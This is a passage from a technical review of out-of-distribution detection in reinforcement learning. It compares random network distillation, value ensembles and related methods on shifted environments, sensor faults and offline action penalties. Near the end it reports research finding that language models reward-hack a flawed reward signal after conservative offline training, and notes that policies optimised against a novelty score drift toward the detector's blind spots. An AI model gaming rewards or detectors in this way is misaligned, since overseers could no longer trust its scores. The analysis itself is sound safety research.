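The posterior is exact only for the prior that the architecture implies. If the real function changes faster between inputs than the kernel allows for, the Bayesian learner is overconfident, and so is a detector that reproduces its variance. The same problem arose in choosing a length scale for Diaz-Bone and colleagues' Fourier priors, but the engineer could at least set that length scale directly.

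### A small test at finite width

Zanger and colleagues checked the equivalence on synthetic data with two-layer networks. They drew ten training inputs and 5,000 test inputs from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution. For both the standard and the Bayesian versions, they compared the variance of 512 separately trained networks with the error of one RND model with 512 outputs. The average squared gap between the two scores fell sharply as the networks became wider, and the trend was already visible at widths used in practice. Some gap would remain even at infinite width, because an estimate from 512 outputs has a random error of about 6%.

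The experiment drew its training and test inputs from the same distribution, so it contained no distribution shift. It supports the claim that RND and ensembles compute similar numbers on a small problem, but it doesn't show that either number can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

### Features, labels and shared faults

The theory excludes *feature learning*, the process by which a network's hidden layers come to represent what matters for its task. Zanger and colleagues call the relationship between RND and ensembles in ordinary networks an open question. An ensemble of value networks may learn to ignore the bridge's position in the lava world, but RND's predictor learns from random outputs instead of rewards, so its training does not similarly encourage it to ignore the position. RND may therefore detect a change that the ensemble misses, but it may also react to changes in the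 scenery that don't affect the task.

The theory also assumes a fixed dataset and training in infinitely small steps until convergence. An exploring agent keeps adding data, so RND does not meet these conditions in its original use. A detector comes closer to meeting them, since engineers can train it to convergence on a fixed dataset before deployment.

The labels don't appear in any of the variance formulas. Suppose two warehouses produce identical sensor readings for 10,000 deliveries. In one, every delivery succeeds, while in the other, success depends on tiny differences in floor temperature. For infinitely wide networks, RND and a plain ensemble each assign a new reading the same uncertainty in both warehouses, although predictions in the second are much more likely to be wrong. This fits Diaz-Bone and colleagues' finding that spread was less strongly linked to error in ensembles that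 ignored the labels.

RND's equivalence to an ensemble means it shares the ensemble's faults, so the equivalence alone doesn't show that RND measures uncertainty well, even though ensembles are the usual baseline. Where a linear kernel makes RND's error vanish far from the data, the members of an ensemble of the same networks also agree with each other. The theorem also implies that running both methods on similar wide networks is unlikely to give two independent kinds of warning, because both rely on the same measure of similarity between inputs.

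### Uncertainty about where a policy leads

RND's error depends only on the current input. A familiar state can still be dangerous if the agent is about to leave the region its data covers. During exploration, RND's second value head accounts for future novelty. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the distillation task itself depend on future states.

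Their method, UVU, also has a fixed random target $g$ and a trainable network $u$. Both take the state, the action and a code $z$ for the task or policy. The target defines an artificial reward for each recorded step:

$$r_g=g(s,a,z)-\gamma\,g(s',a',z)$$

Here $a'$ is the action that the policy being evaluated would take in the next state $s'$. The network $u$ learns the value of this reward in the same way as a Q-network. The true value is $g$, because each step's reward subtracts the discounted value that the next step adds back. The uncertainty is the squared difference $(u-g)^2$.

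If the data follows the policy to the end of the episode, $u$ can recover $g$ and the difference disappears. Suppose instead that the data contains only action $a$ along a chain of states, while the policy would switch to the untried action $b$ in the third state. No data corrects $u$ for action $b$, so suppose it differs from $g$ by 1 there. With $\gamma=0.7$, the difference is 0.7 in the second state and 0.49 in the first, so the squared errors are 0.49 and 0.24. The agent gets a warning in the first state even though it has already seen that state and action. RND's error for the same state and action would be close to zero.

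For infinitely wide networks, half of UVU's expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of Q-functions that also take the code $z$ as input. As with RND, $M$ outputs correspond to $M+1$ ensemble members. On the chain, a UVU model with 128 outputs and an ensemble of 128 Q-functions gave similar patterns of uncertainty across states and policies.

Zanger and colleagues then tested whether agents could use such scores to reject tasks. In their grid world, an agent must go to the door of a given colour. The training data came from a policy that was expert at most tasks but failed systematically at some, such as opening doors in the north wall. At the start of an episode, each agent rejected a fixed number of door colours, those with the highest uncertainty, and then had to attempt one of the rest. The table gives the average return on the smallest and largest grids.

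| Method for rejecting tasks | Grid size 5 | Grid size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| RND with an added uncertainty prior | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Bootstrapped DQN with priors, 3 members | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Bootstrapped DQN with priors, 35 members | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

UVU, with a single model, did about as well as the ensemble of 35. RND without the added prior did worse than random rejection at all six grid sizes. The data covered most combinations of grid and task, including many that the original policy had failed, so the novelty of the starting state was little help in predicting which tasks the agent could complete. An uninformative score should have matched random rejection, so RND's worse results suggest that it tended to reject tasks the agent could do.

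The returns are for the best policy found during training, so they somewhat overstate every method's performance. The experiment tests a mismatch between the policy and the data, not a change in the environment. UVU's networks take only the state, the action and the task code as input, so if an action's effects change after training but the states look the same, UVU's error doesn't change.

### Predicting the variance directly

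One can also use the neural tangent kernel to compute an ensemble's variance without training an ensemble or copying a random function. Computing it directly requires inverting the matrix $k(\mathcal X,\mathcal X)$, which has a row and a column for every training input, and this is infeasible for a large dataset. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues, 2025) avoids the inversion by turning the calculation into a prediction task.

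We can find the variance at a query input $x$ by training a network with each training input labeled by its similarity to $x$, as measured by the kernel. The network's prediction at $x$ equals the term that training subtracts from the initial variance. In the Gaussian example with one training input, the label is 0.61 when the query is one length scale away. The trained network predicts 0.61 × 0.61 = 0.37 at the query, so the variance is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63, as found before.

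This would need a new network for every query, so contextual similarity distillation (CSD) trains one network that takes the query as a second input and learns similarities for many queries at once. At test time, the network receives the input being tested as both inputs. The result is no longer exact, because the network has to generalise to new queries and because learning about one query can interfere with learning about another. To save computation, CSD also replaces the full kernel with the similarity between two inputs' features in the last hidden layer of a random network. CSD is therefore closely related to RND, but it learns to reproduce a random network's similarities instead of its outputs.

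The queries used in training don't need labels. They can be the training inputs, altered copies of them, or examples from the setting where the system will run. Zanger and colleagues tested all three on four collections of small greyscale images: clothing (FashionMNIST), digits (MNIST), letters (NotMNIST) and Japanese characters (KMNIST). They trained on each collection in turn and measured how well each score separated it from the other three and from a damaged copy with altered brightness and contrast and some patches blanked out. The table gives the average AUROC over ten runs for each training collection.

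| Method | FashionMNIST | MNIST | NotMNIST | KMNIST | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.939 | 0.947 | 0.955 | 0.935 | 0.944 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 0.919 | 0.953 | 0.940 | 0.947 | 0.940 |
| CSD, training images as queries | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| CSD, altered copies as queries | 0.978 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.982 |
| CSD, test-domain images as queries | 0.974 | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.986 |

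RND and the ensemble of 15 had almost the same average, and each did better on two collections. This roughly matches the equivalence theory, although the experiment doesn't meet the theory's conditions, because RND's target had fewer layers than its predictor and the ensemble learned to classify images from labels. RND's results also varied more between runs. On KMNIST, the standard deviation of its AUROC was 0.012, compared with 0.001 for the ensemble, so the performance of a single RND detector depends more on its initial weights.

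CSD's advantage is harder to interpret. The version with the highest average used unlabelled images from the shifted collections, which engineers rarely have before an unexpected shift. The version with altered copies trained on random changes in brightness and contrast, which also appeared in the damaged test images. Only the basic version had no such help. It still beat RND and the ensemble on all four collections, but its main image-processing layers had twice as many channels as RND's. Zanger and colleagues also chose every method's settings by AUROC, with FashionMNIST as the familiar collection and the other three as the OOD examples, which is impossible when the shift is unknown.

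CSD also worked for exploration. In a 3D maze with a single reward at the goal, it was the only method that found the goal in every run from all three starting distances, and RND was second best. But in the image test, the detectors mostly had to tell clothes from digits or letters, so the test is weak evidence of how well they detect small changes such as the moved bridge in the lava world.

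## Do value ensembles detect changed environments?

The most direct way to test whether a value ensemble detects distribution shift is to train an agent in one environment, change the environment and check whether the ensemble's members disagree more than before. In such tests, ensembles detect clearly unfamiliar states well but changed physics less consistently. The newest benchmark does not include value ensembles.

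### Swapping the two halves of a grid

In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a 12-by-4 grid with a wall across the middle. The agent started at a random place in the left half and had to reach a random goal in the right half. It lost 1 point per step and earned 100 at the goal. For the test, the researchers swapped the halves, so the agent started on the right and the goal was on the left. Their novelty score was the variance of ten heads' Q-values for the action the agent chose.

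Throughout 10,000 episodes of training, the average variance was higher in the mirrored grid than in the original. Adding a prior function widened the gap. The two dropout methods were unreliable. Their uncertainty sometimes rose as the agent gathered more data, and at some points in training it was lower in the mirrored grid than in the familiar one. Sedlmeier and colleagues had expected one of them, *concrete dropout*, to solve the problem because it learns its dropout rate from the data.

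The results are curves of average uncertainty, with no detection scores. A threshold has to work on single states, and two averages can differ because of a few extreme values even when most of the uncertainty values overlap.

The mirrored grid is also an easy case. The network's input has one entry per cell, which is 1 if the goal is there and 0 otherwise. During training, the entries for the left half were always 0, so training never adjusted the weights attached to them. In the mirrored grid, one of these entries is 1, and its untrained weights affect every head's output. The moved bridge in the lava world is a similar shift, but many real-world changes do not involve an input that was always 0 in training.

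### Larger and smaller shifts

A year later, the same group tested shifts of increasing size in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020). They moved the range of starting positions on the grid to the right and the range of goals to the left, one column at a time. They also used LunarLander, a simulation of a rocket landing on a pad. They trained the agent with pads in the upper left of the screen, then tested it with pads moved towards the lower right in five stages.

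The UBOOD detector flags a state whose variance exceeds the training-data average by more than one standard deviation. If the variances followed a bell curve, it would flag about 16% of familiar states, far too many for a robot that checks its input ten times a second. The paper reports the detector's *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged states that are out-of-distribution (OOD) and the share of OOD states that it flags.

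| Uncertainty estimate | F1 on the grid | F1 on LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped heads, with or without priors | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

With bootstrapped heads, detection improved as the shift grew. On the grid, the score was lowest for the smallest shift and highest at the fifth stage. Dropout showed no such pattern. Priors seemed to help on LunarLander, where heads with priors gave the best result. Heads trained on all the data also separated familiar from shifted states, so detection did not depend on resampling. This fits the explanation for the Atari results, because these environments are also deterministic.

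The score of 0.674 is barely above 0.667, the F1 score that a detector would get by flagging everything in a test with equal numbers of familiar and OOD states. But the poor result is partly due to the labels. At the first stage, four of the five starting columns and four of the five goal columns also occurred in training. If the positions are drawn evenly, 64% of the episodes labeled OOD begin with a combination of columns that the agent could have met before. By the fifth stage, this share is zero. Some of the apparent improvement with larger shifts therefore comes from more accurate labels.

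For safety, it matters more whether disagreement rises when the agent starts to fail. On the grid, the heads' average variance increased from stage to stage as the agent's return fell. With dropout, uncertainty dropped sharply between the second and third stages, even though the return fell then too. The link between variance and return holds for averages over 30 runs, so it doesn't show that variance can predict which episodes will fail.

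### Acting on the warning

A warning helps only if it comes before the damage and the agent has a safer option. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a small number of levels and counted catastrophes on new ones. In a gridworld, acting on the average of an ensemble and blocking dangerous actions with a classifier each reduced catastrophes significantly. Similar methods made no significant difference in CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, but the ensemble's uncertainty helped predict whether a catastrophe would happen within the next few steps. A system needs that prediction to know when to ask a human for help.

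These results are compatible because averaging discards the disagreement. Suppose five ensemble members value a jump at 9, 9, 9, 2 and 1, and waiting is worth 5. The average for jumping is 6, so an agent that acts on the average jumps, even though the standard deviation of 3.7 shows that the members disagree about whether the jump is safe.

*Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) trains an ensemble with prior functions to drive on a simulated highway. The agent measures disagreement by dividing the standard deviation of the members' Q-values for an action by their mean. If the disagreement is above a threshold, the agent treats the action as unsafe and can fall back on a predefined safe one. The ensemble drove better than a standard DQN agent in familiar traffic, and its uncertainty exceeded the threshold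 in situations very different from those in its training.

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean removes the dependence on reward scale, but it makes the score unstable where the mean is close to zero. A standard deviation of 0.5 is 5% of a mean of 10 but 500% of a mean of 0.1. The fallback also has to be safe in the unfamiliar situation. For example, braking hard is a good response to a stationary car ahead but not to a lorry close behind.

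### Changed physics and corrupted images

The 2019 and 2020 tests changed where objects were but not how they moved. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) changed the physics of two simple control tasks and corrupted the images in the Atari game *Pong*. It compared dropout, DropConnect (which switches off random weights instead of units) and an ensemble of separately initialised models. It did not test RND.

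In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the ensemble's average AUROC over five trials was 0.883 when the pole was four times its usual length, and DropConnect's was 0.880. When gravity was ten times its usual strength, the ensemble's average was 0.772. In Pendulum, where the agent swings a pole upright, the ensemble's best average was only about 0.60. Dropout reached 0.684 in Pendulum, but on a different change to the physics, so the two scores are only roughly comparable. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro suggest that some of the difference in results between tasks may arise because the Pendulum agent used a different learning algorithm from the DQN agents in the other two tasks.

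These results are favourably selected. The benchmark tests detection only on changes that make the trained agent fail, and its headline figures are the best of several trials. For the long pole, the ensemble's headline score is 0.993, but its average is 0.883.

For *Pong*, the benchmark gives the best AUROC at several strengths of each corruption, listed here from mild to strong.

| Corruption | Ensemble | DropConnect |
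|---|---|---|
| Random noise on every pixel | 0.647, 0.735, 0.831 | 0.699, 0.749, 0.828 |
| Random black and white pixels | 0.656, 0.769, 0.836 | 0.712, 0.775, 0.822 |
| Motion blur | 0.910, 0.861, 0.841 | 0.707, 0.682, 0.685 |
| Pixelation | 0.823, 0.634 | 0.606, 0.565 |

The ensemble detected noise better as it got stronger, as on Sedlmeier and colleagues' grid, but detected blur and pixelation worse as they got stronger, so a larger shift is not always easier to detect. This is possibly because heavy blur removes the ball and paddles, leaving a nearly empty image on which the members can agree. The ensemble's advantage over DropConnect also depends on the corruption, since DropConnect did better on mild noise of both kinds.

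### Why the type of shift matters

A value ensemble computes its score from the current observation and action. Blur and noise change the observation directly, so the score can change immediately, provided the corruption also changes the features the heads use. A broken sensor may be harder to detect, because if it reads 0 and the working sensor often read 0 too, the members have plenty of data for that value.

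Changed physics does not alter the current observation. The CartPole agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed, but not gravity, so in any given state its heads output the same Q-values, with the same variance, under strong gravity as under normal gravity. The variance can rise only once the changed physics has led the agent into states it rarely visited in training. With the long pole, this happened almost immediately in the episode that Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro plot. With a milder change, the agent may stay in familiar states for a long time, or reach unfamiliar ones only when it is too late to recover.

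A fault can also leave each individual observation normal. Suppose a lander descends 1 metre per step and fires its engine when its height sensor reads 2 metres. From step 5 on, the sensor's readings arrive three steps late.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True height (m) | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Sensor reading (m) | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
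| Change in reading (m) | – | −1 | −1 | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The sensor still reads 3 metres when the lander hits the ground at step 11, so the lander never fires its engine. The agent saw all of these readings thousands of times in training, and the heads' value estimates agree closely for each one, so no threshold on their variance can give a warning. RND would also fail if it scored one reading at a time. A detector that compares consecutive readings could catch the jump from 7 to 9 at step 5, but from step 6 on, the changes between readings are normal too. After that, the only sign is that actions take effect three steps later than they should.

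### Noise that persists over time

Many real faults build up or persist. A smudge on a camera lens distorts every frame in the same way, while most benchmarks before 2024 drew new noise at each step or changed a constant such as gravity. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, tested noise whose values depend on earlier ones:

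$$Y_t=\phi\,Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the noise at step $t$, $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh random number, and $\phi$ sets how much of the previous noise carries over. In a second version, the noise depends on the value two steps earlier. The agents trained with independent noise ($\phi=0$). At a random point in each test episode, the noise became correlated but kept the same overall magnitude.

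Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and $\phi=0.95$. A single reading has the same spread as with independent noise, and the change in the noise from one step to the next has a standard deviation of only 0.32, compared with 1.41 for independent noise. But the average over ten steps has a standard deviation of 0.92, compared with 0.32, because consecutive errors are usually in the same direction and cancel less. An agent that relied on the noise averaging out will drift off course, although the noise looks no more variable at each step than before.

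The leading detector at the time was PEDM, an ensemble of models that predict the next state from the current state and action. Its score is the difference between the predicted and actual next states. When the observation was pure noise, its AUROC was 0.51 for the one-step version and 0.50 for the two-step version, no better than guessing. On control tasks it averaged 0.59 when the noise affected the agent's observations and 0.57 when it affected the environment itself. The one clear exception was a robot-arm task with one-step correlated noise on the observations, where PEDM averaged 0.84.

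Nasvytis and colleagues propose DEXTER, which computes hundreds of statistics over a window of ten steps and measures how easily random splits of the data isolate the result. It scored 0.89 and 0.83 on pure noise and beat the other detectors in 28 of the 30 control settings. On the older kinds of fault, DEXTER was generally better at minor ones and PEDM at severe ones.

They also add up the scores over time. Suppose a score averages 1.0 on familiar data and 1.2 after a fault, and single scores never exceed 2.5. A threshold of 3 on single scores would never trigger an alarm, but the running total of the excess over 1.0 grows by an average of 0.2 per step and passes 3 after about fifteen steps. With this rule, DEXTER took 20 to 28 steps on average to detect correlated pure noise. PEDM with the same rule never detected it within the 200-step episode, because adding up scores only helps if the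 average score rises.

Nasvytis and colleagues tested neither value ensembles nor RND. Both would have difficulty detecting the change, because single observations have the same distribution before and after it. Their scores could rise only if the agent drifted into unfamiliar states, and it is unknown how often that happens in these tasks.

### Rare states and changed transitions

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) separates two problems that the earlier tests mixed. An agent may reach a state it rarely met in training, or a familiar state may lead to a different next state than it used to. Its detector addresses both with five generative networks trained to reconstruct the next state given the current one. A large reconstruction error means the transition was unlikely in training.

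The methods compared include UBOOD and PEDM. The table gives the AUROC for rare states in the original environment and for randomly changed physics. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot.

| Task | UBOOD, rare states | UBOOD, changed physics | PEDM, changed physics | Transition estimation, changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.850 | 0.583 | 0.632 | 0.714 |
| Ant | 0.877 | 0.376 | 0.853 | 0.860 |
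| Pendulum | 0.823 | 0.614 | 0.700 | 0.696 |
| CartPole | 0.755 | 0.669 | 0.647 | 0.737 |

UBOOD recognised rare states well but changed physics poorly. On Ant, its score of 0.376 means that its uncertainty was usually lower after the change than before. This is expected of an uncertainty measure that depends only on the current state and action.

However, Prashant and colleagues describe the UBOOD they tested as the dropout version, which Sedlmeier and colleagues found unreliable. The table therefore gives no definite evidence about bootstrapped heads. Bootstrapped heads would probably show the same gap between the two problems, because they take the same inputs, but they might do better on both. The test was also harder than the one by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, who kept only changes that made the agent fail. Here the changes in physics were random, and some must have been slight, so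 lower scores are to be expected.

A value ensemble can still give a warning that a transition model cannot, because its disagreement, like UVU's error, can come from uncertain states further ahead even when the current transition is ordinary.

The guarantee in the paper's title concerns the share of OOD transitions that the detector catches, but the detector sets its threshold using familiar data. To guarantee 95% detection, it uses a threshold so low that 95% of the errors on familiar transitions exceed it. It raises an alarm only when all five networks' errors exceed the threshold, but this still happens on at least 75% of familiar transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate.

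### Simple statistics and a newer benchmark

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reduces DEXTER's 794 statistics per sensor to two: the average over a window of steps, and the similarity between the latest reading and the rest of the window. It reports accuracy about 5 percentage points above strong baselines on average, with roughly a six-hundredth of the computation. In the example above, correlated noise roughly tripled the spread of the ten-step average, so that statistic alone would register the noise. The paper discusses UBOOD as earlier work, but its headline results include no figure for value ensembles or RND, so they don't show how a bootstrapped agent's own heads compare with these two statistics.

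*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) is the most systematic comparison so far, but it includes neither Bootstrapped DQN nor random network distillation. It tests eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, all with the same trained DQN agent. For seven of the faults, the table gives the best detector, its AUROC, and its false-alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps.

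| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on all sensors | Time-series statistics | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sudden change in the range of readings | Density of familiar states | 0.997 | 1% |
| All movements larger than normal | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% |
| Engine control stuck | Density of familiar states | 0.919 | 51% |
| Movements gradually getting larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% |
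| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% |
| Movements larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% |

Late readings, the fault in the lander example, were among the hardest to detect, even for a model that takes the agent's actions into account. Detection also depends on the size of the change. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when all movements were 15% larger than normal and 0.927 when they were 120% larger.

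One of the eight detectors, "ensemble disagreement", uses models that predict the next state, not the value of an action. Its average AUROC over the nine faults was 0.720, compared with 0.874 for PEDM, which also uses an ensemble of next-state models. PEDM probably did better because it compares its predictions with what happens. If every model predicts that the lander will be at 5 metres and it ends up at 4, the disagreement is zero but the error is 1 metre. Disagreement among value heads has the same weakness, because it involves no comparison with the outcome either.

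The stuck-engine result is more hopeful. The best detector of that fault measured only how common each state was in training, and it worked because the fault soon pushed the lander into unusual states. A value ensemble or RND could detect the fault in the same way, though the 51% false-alarm rate suggests that many of the states the lander passed through were still ordinary.

Mittag and colleagues also found that several detectors gave higher scores later in a flight than earlier, even when the flight had no fault. Labelling the later part of these flights "faulty" gave an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 for five detectors, including ensemble disagreement, and 0.81 for another. They therefore compare each faulty step with the same step of a fault-free flight. The same problem could affect other benchmarks, such as that of Nasvytis and colleagues, which compares steps before and after the fault begins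 within an episode. Starting the fault at a random time reduces the effect but does not remove it, because faulty steps still come later on average.

A high AUROC did not guarantee a quick alarm either. PEDM had the best average AUROC but took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, out of the 334 that remained after the fault began. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out familiar data. This prevents most false alarms, but scores rarely exceed it. Ensemble disagreement had a lower threshold and took 132 steps.

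Sedlmeier and colleagues' value ensembles reached an F1 score of 0.903 on LunarLander, but their test moved the landing pad without changing the sensors, engines or physics. It is unknown how well value heads or RND would detect the faults in OOD-RL-Bench. Testing them would take little new engineering, because the benchmark accepts any detector that can learn from familiar flights and score each step.

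## Can random network distillation detect unfamiliar actions?

Even if its environment stays the same, an agent can go outside its training data by taking an action that the data doesn't contain. In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out, so it has to avoid such actions. Tests in this field suggest that RND can often recognise them, but also that a score that separates familiar from unfamiliar actions can still be useless for training a policy.

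### Why offline agents overrate untried actions

An offline agent might learn from records of human driving or hospital treatment, where experimenting would be dangerous. A DQN-style agent trains towards the usual target, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, where the maximum is over all actions, including those absent from the data. The network's value estimates for these actions are guesses, and taking the maximum tends to select guesses that are too high.

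Suppose the drivers in the dataset always braked in state $s'$, and braking has a correct Q-value of 10. Swerving there would cause a crash, but the network gives it a value of 14. With a reward of 0 and $\gamma=0.9$, the target for the preceding action is 12.6 instead of 9. Training then passes the error back to earlier states.

If an agent that learns by acting overestimated the value of swerving, it would swerve, crash and lower its estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi et al., 2021) describes ordinary reinforcement learning as self-correcting in this sense. An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset, so it can't try the action and correct its estimate.

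### Turning the bonus into a penalty

*Anti-exploration* subtracts a novelty bonus instead of adding it, as exploration methods do. The bonus $b(s,a)$ depends on both the state and the action, because an action can be familiar in one state and unfamiliar in another.

Subtracting the score from the reward would achieve little. The agent trains only on recorded state–action pairs, and their novelty is close to zero. Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore subtract it from the value of the next action, where the overestimate arises:

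$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\bigl[Q(s',a')-\alpha\,b(s',a')\bigr]$$

Suppose the novelty score is 0.1 for braking and 6 for swerving. With a penalty weight of $\alpha=1$, the penalized values are 9.9 for braking and 8 for swerving, so the target is 0.9 × 9.9 = 8.91, close to the correct 9. With $\alpha=0.5$, swerving has the higher value, 11 compared with 9.95 for braking, and the error returns. With a very large $\alpha$, the agent ignores rewards and imitates the dataset.

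For continuous actions such as steering angles, the agent cannot compare every option. Instead, an *actor* network outputs an action, and a *critic* network estimates Q-values. Training adjusts the actor in small steps that raise $Q-\alpha b$.

### Two opposite findings about RND

Rezaeifar and colleagues expected RND to be the natural choice of penalty, but it performed poorly. They tested it on D4RL, a collection of datasets recorded mostly from simulated robots, by comparing its scores for recorded actions with its scores for random actions, recorded actions plus noise, and recorded actions shuffled between states. The scores were all similar, so they concluded that RND was "not discriminative enough".

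A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) did better than RND. It compresses an action and reconstructs it using the state, and the reconstruction error is the novelty score. D4RL scales returns so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. With the CVAE penalty, the agent averaged 50.3 on twelve locomotion datasets. CQL, a leading method that lowers the values of actions outside the data, averaged 52.3. On twelve hand-manipulation datasets, the agent averaged 42.6 and CQL 40.3. Rezaeifar and colleagues suggest that RND may work better on images, because random networks are known to extract meaningful features from them.

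In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on data from a simulated two-legged walker and got the opposite result. RND separated recorded actions from random and noisy ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 Q-networks did.

The predictor's size may explain the difference. In the code that Rezaeifar and colleagues released, the predictor has two fewer layers than the fixed random target. A predictor that is too small cannot copy the target even on recorded actions, so familiar actions keep high scores. Burda and colleagues list this source of error as model misspecification. However, the 2021 paper does not give its RND settings, so Nikulin and colleagues could not confirm the explanation.

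Their test was also easier because it left out the shuffled actions. A shuffled action is an ordinary action that is wrong only for its state, so a detector has to learn which actions go with which states. Random actions can look strange in any state. The result therefore refutes the claim that RND cannot separate actions at all, but leaves open how well RND recognises an ordinary action in the wrong state.

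### A score that the actor cannot follow

Although RND separated the actions, Nikulin and colleagues got poor results when they added it as a penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. The agent scored below CQL, and they suspected that the actor could not find the actions with low penalties.

To test this, they removed the critic and trained the actor only to lower its novelty score while keeping some randomness in its actions. Recorded actions have the lowest scores, so the actor should have learned to copy them. With *concatenation*, the usual design, the target network receives the state and action joined into one list of numbers. Under this design, the actor's novelty score stayed far above that of recorded actions, and its actions sometimes moved further from the recorded ones during training.

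A good detector can fail in this way. In a hypothetical example, an action is a position from 0 to 4, and the dataset contains only position 0.

| Position | 0 (recorded) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumpy score | 0.1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Smooth score | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both scores rank the recorded action below all the others, so each has an AUROC of 1, and a threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes with either. Suppose the actor starts at position 3 and takes small steps that lower the score. It reaches position 0 with the smooth score but stays at 3 with the bumpy one, because both neighbouring positions score higher. A score used as an alarm only has to be above a threshold for unfamiliar actions, but one used as a training objective must also slope down towards familiar actions from wherever the actor is.

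Nikulin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a toy problem with four states and two-dimensional actions. With concatenation, the slopes were noisy and pointed to the recorded actions only from close by. They became smooth, and pointed to the right place from everywhere, when the target used *feature-wise linear modulation* (FiLM) instead. In this design, the action passes through the network, and the state determines how to rescale the hidden units:

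$$h\;\rightarrow\;g(s)\odot h+c(s)$$

Here $h$ lists the values of the hidden units, and $g(s)$ and $c(s)$ give a multiplier and an offset for each unit. If a unit's value is 2, a state that gives it a multiplier of 3 and an offset of −1 changes the value to 5, while a state that gives it a multiplier of −1 and an offset of 0 changes it to −2.

With FiLM in the fixed random target, the actor lowered its score to about the level of recorded actions and learned to copy the dataset's behaviour. Nikulin and colleagues only hypothesise that the smoother slopes explain why this works in larger problems. FiLM may not be the only suitable design, since multiplying state and action features together in every layer gave similar results, though it took more computation.

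The complete method, SAC-RND, averaged 85.2 on 18 locomotion datasets, compared with 73.6 for CQL. EDAC, which uses up to 50 Q-networks, also averaged 85.2. The strongest ensemble in the comparison, RORL, averaged 85.7, but only on 15 of the datasets. SAC-RND averaged 82.3 on those 15, which is 3.4 points lower. A standard SAC-RND run took about 20 minutes, compared with seven hours for an ensemble of 500 Q-networks.

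These results depend on tuning. Nikulin and colleagues chose the penalty weight separately for each locomotion dataset, and the best values ranged from 0.1 to 25. They estimate that getting satisfactory results requires testing at least five trained policies in the real environment. An engineer who uses offline learning because real trials are dangerous may not be able to run these tests.

### Optimising a policy against the score

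Training a policy to keep a novelty score low also amounts to a search for unfamiliar actions that the score wrongly rates as familiar. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar actions are available and a detector catches 99% of them. An agent that picks one at random goes undetected 1% of the time. But training an actor to maximise value minus novelty pushes it towards the ten actions that the detector misses, especially if the critic overrates one of them. An AUROC measured on random or noisy actions gives little information about those ten.

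An exploring agent corrects scores that are too high by visiting those states. An offline actor favors actions whose scores are too low, and it collects no data that could reveal the error. SAC-RND also freezes both RND networks before the actor starts training, so an unfamiliar action with a low score keeps that score throughout training.

Nikulin and colleagues found such blind spots when the predictor was larger than the target. The predictor sometimes generalised to unfamiliar actions and matched the target's output there too, so those actions got low scores. They therefore kept the two networks similar in size. A predictor that is too small is also a problem, because familiar actions keep high scores.

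In the experiment without a critic, the actor with FiLM moved closer to the recorded actions as its RND score fell, so it was not mainly finding unfamiliar actions that RND scored as familiar. But there was also no critic to steer it toward overrated actions. The full agent's high returns suggest that it rarely found disastrous actions, though returns don't measure how often it took unfamiliar actions that happened to work. Results also varied greatly on some tasks. On one maze dataset, SAC-RND averaged 65.5 over four runs, with a standard deviation of 35.7.

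A policy that stays close to its data offline may also become less safe when training continues. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that more conservative offline training made *reward hacking* worse when language models later adapted online. In reward hacking, a model gets high scores from a flawed reward signal without doing the task well. The paper attributes the problem to outputs unlike the reward model's training data.

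### Distributional RND

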